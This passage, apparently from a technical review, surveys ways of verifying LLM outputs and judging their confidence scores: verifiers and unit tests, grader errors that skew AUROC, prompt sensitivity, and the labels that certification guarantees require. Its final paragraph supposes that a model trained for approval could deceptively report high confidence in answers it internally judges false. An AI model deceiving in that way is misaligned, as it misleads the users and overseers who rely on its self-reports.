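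On 100 problems from the Putnam competition, voting rejected 38% of the wrong solutions, the two-stage method 70%, and a version with a trained second stage 90%. If 5% of solutions were right, experts would have to read about 13, 7 and 3 solutions respectively to find each right one. The cut-offs were set using the known grades so that they lost 5% of the right solutions, and they might lose more on new problems.

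### Weak generators and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that a weak model often can't match a strong one by writing programs until one passes the tests, however many it writes. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the checker, and a program counted as correct if it passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

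One coding problem requires a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted every number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended ones. Such false passes made up a larger share of the passing programs from weaker models, and this share changed almost linearly with model strength across GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3.1 and Command families. For some weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

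Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. When the penalty was 4 points, submitting a program raised the expected score only if it had more than an 80% chance of being correct. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even when computation didn't count against the score. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. At low penalties, the best limit was much higher for some model families, including Code Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

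Later work has qualified these results by finding that the extended tests are too strict in places. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers inspected programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones, only about half were wrong. So some of the 2024 "false positives" were probably acceptable programs that handled an ambiguous case differently. Stroebl and colleagues expected ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but didn't test this.

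Their measure is also easy to confuse with f. They measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar used their data to measure f, the share of wrong programs that passed, and found that it rises. On HumanEval, f went from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both trends can hold at once because stronger models write fewer wrong programs, even though the tests pass a larger share of them. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, 88% of its passing programs are correct. If a model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, 97% are correct.

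The same thing happens when a language model does the checking. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers caught fewer of the errors made by stronger generators. The accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank by 75.7% when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This is more favorable to weak generators than the 2024 result from Stroebl and colleagues, but that study gave a checker only to the weak model.

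A checker's error rate on one generator is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats f as a property of each question and recommends measuring it only on the generator's own mistakes. Adjusting the cut-off for each generator may be enough to correct for the difference if the checker outputs a score, but unit tests have no cut-off to adjust. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of them let through more wrong answers from the larger model. With the cut-off set separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did.

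### When the grader is wrong

AUROC, ECE and the Brier score all depend on knowing which answers were right. For open-ended answers, a program usually decides this. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automated graders. Only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human judgments.

To see what difference this makes, they had people grade short factual answers from four small Llama and Qwen models. They ranked seven confidence scores by AUROC using the human grades, then repeated the ranking with automated graders, from exact text matching to GPT-5.4 mini. They called graders with an F1 above 0.7 "good" and those below 0.3 "bad". F1 combines the share of right answers a grader recognises with how often it is correct when it calls an answer right. The table shows four of the results.

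| Answers | Confidence score | AUROC, human grades | Rank, human grades | Average rank, good graders | Average rank, bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Stated confidence | 0.92 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ambiguous questions | P(True) | 0.79 | 1 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unambiguous questions | Length-adjusted probability | 0.79 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Entropy, without grouping by meaning | 0.67 | 7 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

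With bad graders, the truly best score had an average rank between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Good graders did much better, but still lowered the best score's AUROC by as much as 0.11.

Graders make two kinds of error: they mark right answers wrong, for instance because the wording is unusual, and they mark wrong answers right. If these errors had nothing to do with the confidence scores, they would blur the comparison without reordering it. Let a be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and b the share marked wrong that are really right. The measured AUROC would then be

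½ + (1 − a − b) · (true AUROC − ½)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an AUROC of 0.92 would appear as 0.75 and one of 0.69 as 0.61. The better score loses more because it starts further above 0.5, but it still ranks higher, barring random variation.

The order of the scores changes when a grader's mistakes correlate with one of them. For example, a strict grader may reject a correct answer because it is long, and an answer's total probability also falls with length. A score based on that probability then looks better than it should for ranking the answer low, and a score that correctly ranked it high looks worse. Ilia and Aziz note that length is a known source of this problem. Graders of similar quality can also favour different scores. In their Llama 8B results, a word-overlap grader seemed to penalise stated confidence more than the language-model graders did, while GPT-5.4 mini seemed to penalise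 the answer's probability more.

The paper recommends checking a small sample by hand and testing whether the grader puts the scores in the same order as people do, which a high F1 doesn't guarantee. Its own sample was small, with 100 answers per combination, but the finding is still a reason to discount AUROC differences of a few hundredths between methods whenever a program graded free-form answers. This problem affects multiple-choice tests much less.

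### The same answer under a different prompt

A score can change when someone rewords the instructions, even though it should depend on what the answer means. Xia and colleagues measured this on short factual questions with nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They used ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and seven ways of asking the model to state its confidence.

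The spread in the table is the average standard deviation of an answer's score across prompts. Sensitivity is how much more the score moved when the answer's meaning changed than when only its wording changed.

| Score | Spread across prompts | Sensitivity to meaning | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.061 | 0.229 | 0.774 | 0.276 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.084 | 0.194 | 0.729 | 0.287 |
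| Answer probability, rescaled | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.766 | 0.239 |
| Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.629 | 0.382 |
| Trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.754 | 0.211 |
| Random numbers | 0.272 | 0.091 | 0.489 | 0.337 |

P(True) had the best AUROC, but its score for a single answer could vary widely with the prompt. For one correct answer from GPT-4o, it ranged from 0.38 to 1.00. A system that releases answers scoring above 0.5 would have released this one under some prompts and withheld it under others.

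The trained classifier, a small model that read the question and answer, was far steadier. Its sensitivity was lower than that of random numbers, so it may have been steadier partly because its scores depended less on the answer. A score based only on the question's difficulty would be perfectly steady. The rescaled probability looks steady because its scores fall in a narrow range, which reduces both spread and sensitivity. In the published examples, nearly all of its scores lie between 0.57 and 0.70.

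Stated confidence also varies less than it appears to in the table. It was the only method for which Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence itself. When they varied the instruction to answer, as they had for the other methods, its spread was 0.032, about half that of P(True). They didn't test agreement among samples. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct and which meant the same, so the results also include some grading error.

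Developers can avoid some of this by keeping the prompt fixed after they set a cut-off, because each edit to the prompt changes what the cut-off means. Keeping the prompt fixed doesn't make the score more accurate.

### What a guarantee costs in labels

A graded calibration set can supply a cut-off for any kind of score, as long as new questions resemble the graded ones. Some methods also guarantee that at most a share α of the accepted answers are wrong. This guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning that it assumes nothing about how scores relate to correctness. It can fail with probability up to δ, because the calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance. If there isn't enough evidence to support any cut-off, the method gives no guarantee and the system accepts no answers.

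Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, worked out how much evidence this takes. Suppose m calibration answers lie above a cut-off and all are right. If the true error rate there were α, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − α)^m. A standard method that tries 20 cut-offs divides δ by 20 to allow for the repeated attempts, so it needs

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ / 20

With α and δ both at 0.1, m must be at least 51. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, the method needs about 195 accepted answers. The total number of graded answers must be larger, since only some lie above the cut-off.

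Balaji tested the method on GSM8K solutions from seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 67 to 158 calibration problems each, about as many as an expert might grade by hand. The main results cover three kinds of score for each model, or 21 combinations. When the target was the model's overall error rate, the method accepted between 32% and 86% of the answers in most cases and issued no certificate in the rest. A useful target has to be stricter, but at three quarters of the overall error rate, the method issued a certificate in no more than 10% of random calibration sets for 15 of the 21 combinations.

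Better models can be harder to certify. Qwen3-8B got only about 9% of the problems wrong, so certifying even that error rate required accepting 58 of the 74 calibration answers without an error. The set contained about seven errors, so a mediocre score would have had to rank all of them among the bottom 16 answers.

The guarantee also covers less than it seems to. It limits how often the whole procedure fails, and issuing no certificate counts as a success. Among certificates that the method does issue, the chance of a wrong one can be as high as

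δ / (probability of issuing a certificate)

If δ is 0.1 and the method issues a certificate one time in ten, the limit is 1, so every certificate could be wrong. In one simulated setting, the method issued a certificate only 0.4% of the time and 69% of those were wrong, but that means it issued a wrong certificate in fewer than 0.3% of all cases. Most of the failures in these simulations were mild, with error rates typically 4% to 12% above the target.

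A modified method fixes the cut-offs in advance and starts testing at one with enough answers above it. On average, it accepted 16% of answers at the stricter target, up from 5%. More labels help if the score is good. In a simulation of the modified method, about 500 calibration problems were enough to certify half the answers using a score with an AUROC of 0.76, but even 3,000 were not enough with an AUROC of 0.66.

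Labels from one task, however many there are, can't guarantee the error rate on another. P(IK) had the same problem with calibration. Balaji applied cut-offs from GSM8K to other reasoning tests. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. Accepted answers were typically barely more accurate than the full set.

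Choosing the highest-scoring of several samples can also break the guarantee. For one probe, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 times the target with 1 sample to 1.52 times with 32, though another probe showed no increase. Calibrating on answers chosen in the same way restores the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers.

### Truth, consensus and deception

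Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, and that their experiments didn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say". Better calibration data would not remove either limit. Where people are right, a model that predicts the accepted answer and a model that tracks the truth get the same P(True) scores. Their scores would differ on questions where accepted opinion is wrong or where the model has worked out something people don't know, but reliable answer keys are hardest to get for those questions. A classifier trained on human grades has the same limitation.

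The other limit is that P(True) relies on the model to report its own assessment honestly. Kadavath and colleagues raised the possibility that a model trained to win human approval could learn to deceive, but they didn't test for it. Such a model could give a high probability of "True" to an answer it internally represents as false, and do so only on questions where deception helps it. Good calibration on ordinary test questions would not rule this out.
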